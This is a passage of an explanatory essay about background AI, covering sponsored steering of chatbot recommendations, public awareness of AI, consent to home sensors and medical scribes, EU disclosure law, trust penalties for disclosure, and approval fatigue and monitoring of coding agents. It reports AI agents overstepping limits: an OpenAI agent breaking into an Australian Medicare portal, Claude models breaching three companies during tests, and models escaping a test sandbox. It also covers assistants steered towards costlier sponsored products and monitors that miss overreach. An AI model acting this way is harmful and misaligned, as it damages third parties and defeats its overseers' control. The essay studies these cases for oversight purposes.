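That worry applies less to an ad that stands apart from the answer than to one inside it, but OpenAI also says it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Advertisers use "native" for ads that resemble the content around them, although OpenAI may only mean features built into the app. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares ad placements by showing people the same answer with the same ad before it, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without the word "Sponsored", and asking which version they prefer. An advertiser could learn from this which placement annoys people least, but people may prefer a placement because they hardly notice the ad.

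A company can also influence the recommendation itself. In an earlier study of 23 AI models, the company running a chat assistant gently steered it towards sponsored products, and most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test with 12 models and found that a short request from the user for a table greatly reduced the problem. The most effective request made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average in ten openly available models, and eliminated them in two OpenAI models.

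This is the clearest case against background AI in particular, because a user can easily defeat the influence by asking for a table. A user who has left the booking to an agent never asks for one and may never see the cheaper flight. A "Sponsored" label wouldn't help her unless the agent showed it to her before it paid. The test involved chat assistants, so it doesn't show how often an agent that books flights by itself would choose the sponsored one.

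## How well notices, labels and consent work

Advocates of transparency argue that people are entitled to know when AI is present, because otherwise they can't consent to it, object to it or get its mistakes corrected. The same reasoning applies to paid placement, where a traveller who knows that an airline paid for the top place in a list can ask to see the other flights. A patient can't turn down an AI scribe she doesn't know about. A job applicant has little reason to ask for a human reviewer if she doesn't know that software ranked her. A client who doesn't know that an AI agent wrote a strange reply may think the firm has changed its terms, instead of calling to check.

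Part of this claim doesn't depend on whether notices work. A patient who would have agreed to a recording may still feel wronged on learning that nobody asked her, and no experiment on labels could show she is wrong. The rest is practical. Knowing about the AI helps her refuse or correct it only if she understands what the notice covers, has an alternative, and has time to choose it. In *Invisibility and the Meaning of Ambient Intelligence*, Crutzen (2006) raised a similar problem about homes full of hidden sensors and software, and asked how people surrounded by autonomous agents could keep enough room to doubt them.

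### How many people know they are using AI

In late 2024 the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that works on responsible technology, asked American adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. But 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counts as AI-enabled, and 83% had used at least four. The six were weather forecasts, streaming services, online shops, social media, navigation apps and virtual assistants such as Siri or Alexa. The survey sampled 3,975 people from a panel that Gallup recruits at random, and Gallup (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points.

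Gallup concluded that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it. That figure includes people who weren't sure whether they used AI as well as those who said they didn't, and it depends heavily on what people call AI. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Someone may know that her navigation app predicts traffic and still not think of it as AI.

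The survey could also overstate how much people know. Some of the 36% who said yes may have been thinking only of a chatbot, without knowing that their weather app used AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* describes the 36% as people who realise that these products use AI, but Gallup's question can't show that.

Among people who said they hadn't used an AI product that week, 35% had used a virtual assistant. This figure is harder to explain away because users speak to these assistants and hear them answer, which makes them among the most noticeable AI products.

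Newer surveys don't show whether awareness has grown, because they asked different questions. Brookings cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56% of American adults said they used AI tools and 28% used them at least weekly. In a Pew Research Center survey, 57% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33% had ever used a chatbot, so at least 24% of respondents must have been counting something other than chatbots. People who interact with AI may not think they are using an AI tool, so the Pew and YouGov figures can both be right.

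Asking people about particular products would be more informative. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* did this with six everyday uses of AI and found that many Americans recognised common ones, but fewer could identify all six.

This ignorance matters more for some products than for others. A person who doesn't know that AI helped to forecast rain loses very little, since she would probably check the forecast anyway. She has more reason to care about a microphone in the room.

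### Microphones and cameras that people forget

People can know about a sensor and then forget it. *White Noise from the White Goods?* (Urquhart, 2018) describes a study of smart thermostats in which residents were frustrated at first and worried about losing control, but stopped thinking about the thermostats once they worked properly. It also cites a study of long-term monitoring in homes, in which residents got used to the sensors and adjusted their behaviour.

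Consent given at installation is weak because people can forget the device. A couple who put a camera in their kitchen in March have agreed to it in the ordinary sense, and they could unplug it. By November, they may argue about money in front of it without remembering it is there. They would have to think of it again before they could decide whether to keep it.

Other members of the household may never have had a choice about being monitored. Urquhart describes a study of parents who used smart locks and cameras to check when their teenagers came and went. The equipment was convenient and made the home safer, but it affected trust between parents and children. Most of the benefit goes to the person who buys a sensor, and the people it records may experience it only as spying.

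Visitors have even less say. A guest who learns at dinner that the loudspeaker has a camera can ask her host to unplug it, say nothing, or go home. Few people would leave a dinner over a loudspeaker, so her staying is poor evidence that she consented. She also can't know what happens to the recording. A Digital Trends opinion piece about OpenAI's rumoured speaker notes that several technology companies have acknowledged that contractors listen to a small share of voice recordings, including some that assistants made by accident.

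Phones show an indicator when an app is using the microphone or camera. The indicator helps the owner, who is looking at the screen, but not the person across the table. Altman's complaint that nobody can tell when a phone on the table is recording applies at least as much to a device with no screen.

Some people are trying to solve this without waiting for manufacturers. Digital Trends describes an app that detects nearby smart glasses, a start-up's device that interferes with nearby microphones, and restaurants that ban smart glasses. Bystanders have to get the app or the device themselves, which requires knowing about the danger first. A restaurant's ban protects all diners, including those who have never heard of smart glasses, but staff have to recognise the glasses to enforce it.

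The columnist would prefer a physical shutter that covers the camera and a switch that cuts off the microphone. These are clearer than a small light or icon, because a guest can see that a shutter is closed without learning what a colour means. But she can't tell from them what the speaker recorded before she arrived, or whether it sent anything to the company. OpenAI has not yet explained how its device will handle recordings.

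### Asking a patient about the scribe

Ambient scribes should be an easier case for consent. A medical visit has a clear beginning, the doctor and patient are in the same room, and the doctor can ask, as Gordon does and WashU's physicians must. If the patient refuses, the doctor can type the note as before. Unlike the dinner guest, the patient can refuse without having to leave.

The patient may still find it hard to say no. The doctor she came to for help is the one asking, and she may worry about seeming difficult. She also has only a few seconds to decide. If the doctor says that an app will take notes so that he can look at her instead of the screen, he has described the benefit accurately but hasn't told her which company processes the audio, how long it keeps the recording, or whether anyone can use it to improve the software. A full explanation would take up much of the time the scribe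 was supposed to save.

An AI scribe may gain new functions after a patient has consented to its use. Scribe companies are moving into billing codes and medical orders, so a patient who agreed to note-taking last year may now be talking to software that proposes a prescription. A hospital that relies on her earlier consent is treating her agreement to one product as agreement to another.

Other people also complicate consent. A husband, an interpreter or an adult daughter may speak during the consultation, and the doctor can ask them for consent. But a patient describing her family history may also reveal the illness of her sister, whom the doctor can't ask.

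Recording without consent can also be illegal. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record visits without proper consent. He also alleged that his medical record included a statement that he had agreed to the recording, although nobody had asked him.

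These are allegations, but they point to a weakness in how hospitals might document consent. If software adds a standard sentence saying that the patient agreed, it will appear even if nobody asked the patient, and a doctor who skims the note may miss it. A recording of the patient's answer would be better evidence, but the recording would have to start before the patient agreed to it.

### What European law requires

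The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general rules on telling people about AI. Article 50 divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them in their work.

| Part of Article 50 | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | AI use that is obvious; some systems for fighting crime |
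| Paragraph 2 | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect that AI made or altered it | Help with standard editing; systems that don't substantially change what the user put in; some systems for fighting crime |
| Paragraph 3 | Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people into categories from biometric data | Tell the people exposed to the system that it is operating | Some systems for fighting crime |
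| Paragraph 4 | Deployers that create deepfakes, or publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Lighter duties for art and satire; text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility; some uses for fighting crime |

Paragraph 5 requires that people be given clear, accessible information no later than their first interaction or exposure. The last two paragraphs keep other legal duties in place and allow for codes of practice on detecting and labelling AI content.

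Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some dates. It was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer ones had to do so immediately. The transition is over except for the interoperability requirements, which concern whether watermark detection tools work across different systems. Companies have until 2 February 2027 to meet those, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

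According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, content that entered circulation before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. Much of this older material will remain unmarked, so readers can't treat the absence of a mark as proof that a person made something.

The European Commission has also written guidelines on how to apply Article 50. On 20 July, it approved the draft text and said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

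### When AI is obvious

A company doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission's draft guidelines apply this test to an average member of the system's target audience, as Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains. Under the draft, deployers of deepfakes should instead consider the audience that actually sees the content, which may be varied.

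The exception makes sense for an app called an AI chatbot, because telling its users that it is an AI chatbot adds nothing. But the exception assumes an average well-informed user, and Gallup's results suggest that many real people would miss AI that such a user would notice. Companies might reasonably consider a virtual assistant to be obvious AI, yet a third of the people who said they hadn't used AI that week had used a virtual assistant.

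The exception could also cover more cases as AI becomes more common. If people come to expect AI on every customer-service line, a company could argue that it no longer needs to tell callers they are talking to one. A caller from a small town whose bank has always had human staff might still not expect AI. Whether she gets a notice would depend on the bank's target audience and on how courts and regulators interpret the guidelines.

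### What Article 50 leaves out

The effect on background AI is uneven. Paul, Weiss says the duty in paragraph 1 covers agents as well as chatbots and voice assistants. A mail agent that writes directly to clients would therefore usually have to be designed to tell them it is AI. If the agent only drafts a reply and its user sends it, the client is corresponding with a person, so paragraph 1 may not help the client. The software's maker may have to put a machine-readable mark in the text, but the client won't see it without a tool that detects it. The agent's choice of which messages to answer isn't generated content or, in any ordinary sense, an interaction with the people it ignores.

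The rules leave much the same gap for an AI scribe's note. A doctor who reads the note years later has no right to a visible label under paragraph 4, because the note isn't a publication on a matter of public interest. Article 50 also doesn't generally require anyone to ask a patient before recording her. Privacy and medical law govern that.

The dinner guest gets a notice under paragraph 3 only if the loudspeaker infers her emotions or sorts her by biometric data, and only if the person using it counts as a deployer. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities as deployers, so her host probably has no duty to tell her. Article 50 gives her little protection if the speaker only listens, but if it talks to her, its maker must have designed it to identify itself as AI unless that is obvious.

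Other laws cover some of these gaps, but a company can still comply with Article 50 while many of the people its AI affects are unaware of the AI.

### Two California laws

American states have passed narrower rules. Since January 2025, clinics and doctors' offices in California that use generative AI to write to patients about their medical condition have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. They don't need the disclaimer if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message.

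The exception for human review resembles the one in Article 50(4), and it makes sense if the reviewer checks the message. A doctor who corrects a draft and takes responsibility for it has done what the patient would expect. But the disclaimer is also dropped when the doctor has stopped reading the drafts closely, so the exception may take away the patient's warning when she needs it most.

Another California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation and suggest a break. Repeated reminders help users who were told once and forgot, but users may also learn to ignore them, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms.

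### People who admit to using AI

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person or organisation that discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants, that compared people or organisations that disclosed using AI with others that did not. Trust fell with disclosure in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

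Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output. Their 2025 paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. The overall pattern was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

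A follow-up, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tested why disclosing AI use can lower trust. In it, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their colleagues. Half saw that the director had used ChatGPT to draft the letter, while the others saw only a loading wheel. Trust averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium.

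Participants who saw the disclosure also considered the director's way of working less typical, and rated him as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice that something is unusual, and then ask whether the person is doing his job and means what he says. The experiment is stronger evidence that disclosure reduces trust than that the judgements occur in this order, because the researchers randomly assigned the disclosure but only measured the judgements.

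If they are right about the sequence, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. Participants would no longer notice anything unusual, so they might not go on to doubt the director's commitment. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is still unclear whether this will happen.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty. They showed 547 people a message and varied whether its author was a person, an AI system or a person with AI help. People judged the message more harshly when AI wrote it or helped write it, so a writer who only gets help from AI may still face the penalty.

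Not every disclosure reduced trust in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI or a detailed account. The results suggested a trade-off between readers' wish for more openness and their trust in the article. With only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. An exploratory marketing study by Dapko suggests that openness about AI can strengthen customers' ties to a brand, but Dapko calls for further research with samples that allow broader conclusions.

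Critics of disclosure rules can argue that the rules punish honesty. A job applicant who admits to using AI for her cover letter competes against others who used it and kept quiet. Schilke and Reimann themselves warn that disclosure may encourage concealment and penalise people who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good. Glessmer (2025) points out that universities expect students to declare their use of AI and that students want the same from their teachers, but a teacher who does so may lose trust.

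But the lost trust also supports people's right to know when AI was used. Employees who trust a director less because ChatGPT drafted a dismissal letter evidently think it matters who wrote it. They may be right, since the letter ends someone's job and they may want to know how much thought went into it. If disclosure changed nobody's opinion, critics could call it pointless. The loss of trust is unfair mainly where the AI changed nothing readers have reason to care about, as when it corrects a comma, or where competitors hide their own AI use.

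### Labels that don't weaken the message

The best direct test, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), found that labels did not protect readers from AI persuasion. Such protection might have justified the burden labels place on honest users. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. The policies were little known and not very partisan, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An OpenAI model wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote their message, some that a human policy expert did, and some nothing about the author.

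The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 larger). Even at the favourable end of that range, the label would have prevented less than a fifth of the persuasion. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

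In this experiment, nearly 95% of the people shown the AI label believed that AI had written the message, so most had noticed the label. They still found the arguments about as convincing as the other participants did.

The design may have favored the AI-labeled messages, however. The label described an expert model, which sounds more authoritative than "AI-generated", and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can judge without knowing the author. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might matter more for personal or emotional writing. Older participants did respond about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one. But participants in a paid survey may read a label more carefully than someone scrolling on a train, so everyday labels could have even less effect.

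The results of earlier studies conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but didn't change what people thought of the advice or whether they would use it. The second result is consistent with the experiments on trust, because readers can think less of a person for using AI and still accept what the text says.

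This combination weakens the case for labels as a defence against influence, because a sender who discloses AI use loses some trust while the message may persuade as well as before. The warnings about slanted writing assistants failed in a similar way, even though they told people about the bias and not just that AI was involved. A reader who learns that AI wrote an argument still doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it.

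A label is more useful when it tells someone what to do next. For example, if a patient reads that AI wrote a message about her test results and that she can ring a nurse, she has a way to check it.

### Who else reads a label

Defenders of disclosure reply that labels also serve people other than the reader. A journalist investigating five hundred similar letters to a council could look for marks that show AI wrote them. A court may need to know whether a photograph is real. A regulator that suspects a company of passing off its chatbot as human staff can do little without evidence of when the chatbot was in use. Gallegos and colleagues say that labels may also help people decide what to read or limit the spread of AI material, though they tested neither.

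These people have time to look, and they don't need the ordinary reader to notice anything. Machine-readable marks suit them well because the marks take up none of the reader's attention. But a missing mark proves little, since a person can retype a text or run it through another program, and dishonest senders are more likely to remove marks than honest ones.

Better detection could nevertheless make honesty less costly. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls even further when somebody else exposes a person's use of AI. A sender who cares only about keeping trust would therefore gain from concealment only if:

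chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure

Suppose a person who uses AI would lose 16 points of trust by disclosing it and 24 if she hid it and was found out. On average, hiding it loses her less trust as long as the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. If nobody can detect AI, keeping quiet is the obvious choice, and a rule that relies on voluntary compliance mostly affects scrupulous people. She does better to disclose it when marks and inspections raise the chance of exposure above two-thirds.

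Legal exceptions can undo this. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a memo in which the editor-in-chief of Business Insider told journalists they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers. Under Article 50, a European publisher could do the same if a person reviewed each story and someone took editorial responsibility. Its readers would have to rely on the editor, as they did before AI, and a regulator would need the publisher's own records to check whether anyone had really reviewed the stories.

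## Who watches an agent that its user has stopped watching

An AI company can claim that users approve whatever its agents do, just as a publisher can claim that an editor reviewed every story. In both cases, somebody may have clicked a button without reading. This is more likely with an agent, because an agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and asks its user before each one. At 10 seconds per request, she spends 33 minutes a day answering, and a request interrupts her about every two and a half minutes during an eight-hour day. These numbers are illustrative but realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user message set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Someone who sends 20 messages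 a day would reach about 200 actions, although Claude Code doesn't ask about harmless ones such as reading a file.

An agent that interrupts this often is no longer background AI, so its user has a good reason to turn off its requests or stop reading them.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's engineers call the second habit "approval fatigue". It resembles automation complacency, but it comes from too many questions rather than too few failures.

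Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since someone who read every request would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users still want to make the choices in a plan, but they have mostly handed over the choice of whether to run a particular command.

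To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

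The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But the stakes were the same throughout, so low stakes don't explain why the testers did worse later on. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click.

Users describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

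Even a user who reads an agent's request may not be able to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request may show a short command that starts a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files.

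Users could avoid many requests by setting rules in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that this gave less protection than reviewing every action. In the experiment, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of them outside the task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40%, though they felt as much in control as the other participants. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

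Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because an action counted as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the user might welcome it. For example, most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

Yan's participants still did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, each describing an action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. People may be reasonably good at approving a few requests they understand, which is a reason for agents to ask less often and more clearly.

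### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examines how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.)

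Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. A user who interrupts has usually noticed something, so the interruptions show that some users are still paying attention. A fall in approvals therefore doesn't by itself mean that people have stopped supervising.

However, the rise in interruptions doesn't show that users supervise as well as before. New users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so some of the increase may be corrections that users once made by refusing and now make by interrupting. The averages may also combine users who leave the agent alone for an hour with users who watch and interrupt constantly. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, too, which would need more corrections however closely users watched.

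In 32% of cases, people interrupted the agent to correct it or give it missing technical information, and in 17% they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping something dangerous isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. A count of interruptions also leaves out any mistakes the user missed.

Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the result before they use it. The owner of a mail agent can't test whether a reply will offend a client. Only 0.8% of actions taken by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models appeared to be irreversible, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is a mail agent's main job.

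People also seem less involved in harder tasks. They had some part in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

Approvals have since become a weaker sign of how much users trust the agent, because someone who never approves an action manually may now just have kept the default settings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which software rather than the user checks the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

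Salerno and colleagues' survey is more recent and comes from outside Anthropic, though it relies on self-reports. Of the practitioners, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. Yet 62.6% had doubted that an agent was really doing what it claimed. One interviewee said they couldn't tell what "sub-agents", the helpers an agent gives part of its work to, were doing.

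### An action that only an overseer can see

Other people can see an agent's actions even when its user doesn't. The owner of an email agent may never read a reply it sends, but her employer could find it in a log, and the agent's maker could have software check it before it goes out.

When a user stops watching an agent, oversight depends on who else can see its actions and whether they can do anything about them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, describes three ways to make agents more visible, which are activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. It also considers the risks to privacy and of concentrating power. Outside audits are another way to make agents visible, but they usually depend on records from the other methods.

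### Activity logs

A log records an agent's inputs and actions. Whoever holds the log, whether the user, her employer or the agent's maker, can reconstruct how a bad reply came about. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records automatically. This gives agents an advantage over human staff, who don't write down every option they consider.

But a log helps only if somebody reads it, and agents produce records faster than people can read them. A user who won't read 200 requests during the day is unlikely to read 200 log entries in the evening. The log may also show which command the agent ran but not what the command did.

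The company that supplies the model may have only part of the record. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to link requests from agents built by other companies. It might process one request to read a contract and another to send an email without knowing that they came from the same agent. Each request could look harmless even if the email gave away the contract's terms.

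A mail agent's log would also contain messages from clients who never agreed to the agent's use. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, lists ways to protect users' privacy, including letting people delete logs after a time and not recording inputs and outputs. These measures also protect the clients, but they remove the evidence needed to investigate a mistake.

### Agent identifiers

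An identifier lets other people and companies know they are dealing with an agent. It can also show which developer is accountable for the agent, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends. Unlike watermarks, which mark text, images or audio, an identifier covers everything an agent does, including its use of other software. It could be attached to a hotel booking or a form the agent submits.

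This helps people who can't see the user's log. A client who receives a strange reply could see that an agent sent it and ask the firm whether it meant what the agent wrote. A website could block a misbehaving agent and report it to its developer. The email address that OpenAI plans to give each dot would do part of this.

Like a number plate, an identifier lets a witness report an agent but doesn't show what else the agent has done. It works only if the agent's operator attaches it and the people the agent deals with know how to use it. If the identifier never changes, websites could use it to track the agent's owner, for example by linking her doctor's appointment with her job applications. Changing it regularly would protect her, but then the company that issued it might be the only one able to connect a complaint to the right agent.

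### Monitoring by other software

Logs and audits usually reveal a mistake after it has happened, but monitoring software can stop an action before it takes effect. This matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model checks each potentially risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user.

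In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a user whose agent took 200 actions a day would see an average of less than one wrongful block a day, instead of up to 200 requests for approval. But the monitor also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

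In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a version her colleagues share.

Someone other than the user who watches an agent can see what it did, but not always what the user wanted. Such monitoring should work best against actions that almost nobody would want, such as deleting a company's customer records. It is much less likely to stop a polite email that turns down an invitation the user wanted to accept, because nothing about the email looks wrong.

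The monitor must also continuously process the user's instructions and the agent's actions, which is more intrusive than keeping a log that no one opens unless there is a complaint. If a few large companies monitor most agents, they will hold a great deal of information about what people delegate and will decide which actions to block.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor can ask questions that a company may prefer to avoid, such as whether its monitor works as well as the company claims. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* argues that government agencies should work with developers to understand how agents behave. It notes that researchers have protected privacy by giving agents test tasks rather than studying real users.

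Test tasks may not reveal what happens in ordinary use, however, and records of ordinary use are difficult to check. Because of privacy restrictions, Anthropic's researchers could not manually inspect the data behind the February figures, so they had Claude classify it. An outside auditor would need either more access to users' conversations than those researchers had or some way to check an AI model's classifications without reading the conversations.

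An auditor also usually works from samples, long after the event, and depends on the company having kept the right records. She could tell a regulator that an agent's maker investigates complaints slowly, but she probably wouldn't find the one email that caused a user to lose a client.

### Two cases in 2026

Even companies that keep extensive records can take months to discover what their agents have done. Two cases from 2026 illustrate this, although neither involved a consumer product or anything designed to go unnoticed. In one, OpenAI was running an agent internally without the safeguards its public models usually have. In the other, Anthropic was testing the hacking abilities of its Claude models.

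| | OpenAI agent and Medicare | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known breach | 19 June | April |
| Company finds it | By 12 August | By 24 July |
| Company notifies those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 30 July |

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June, Australian time, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents later released in parliament. OpenAI took up to nearly eight weeks to discover the breach, in a review covering billions of agent runs, and another four weeks to report it.

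OpenAI sent its report to an email address for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

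OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The government nevertheless set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The case has strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

Anthropic found its breaches because a mistake at OpenAI prompted it to look for them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began a review of its own tests that eventually covered 141,006 runs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that by 24 July Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

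The models were supposed to work in simulated networks without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company running the tests, knew that the machines were online, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model's malicious code ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs.

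Anthropic took about a day to find breaches that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The evidence was already in its records, but nobody had looked for it. OpenAI, by contrast, had documented the breach by 12 August, but Services Australia couldn't begin to investigate until September. Someone therefore has to check the records and quickly tell the people who can act on them.

A user whose background agent makes a mistake is unlikely to have a team that can search billions of runs. On the other hand, both companies were using models without some of their usual safeguards. The two cases show that developers can be slow to notice what their agents do, but not how often a consumer's agent would do anything similar.

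### When monitoring is better than a tired user

Supporters of background agents can reply that users lose little by looking away if someone better at spotting problems is watching. Bank customers don't inspect every card payment as it goes through, because the bank has specialists and software to detect fraud. Likewise, a monitor that never gets tired may be safer than a person who clicks "approve" fifty times in a morning.

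Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers is the best evidence for this. The company's monitor blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%, and did equally well in short and long sessions. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands the monitor missed, so requiring human approval in addition to the monitor would have added almost no protection in that setting.

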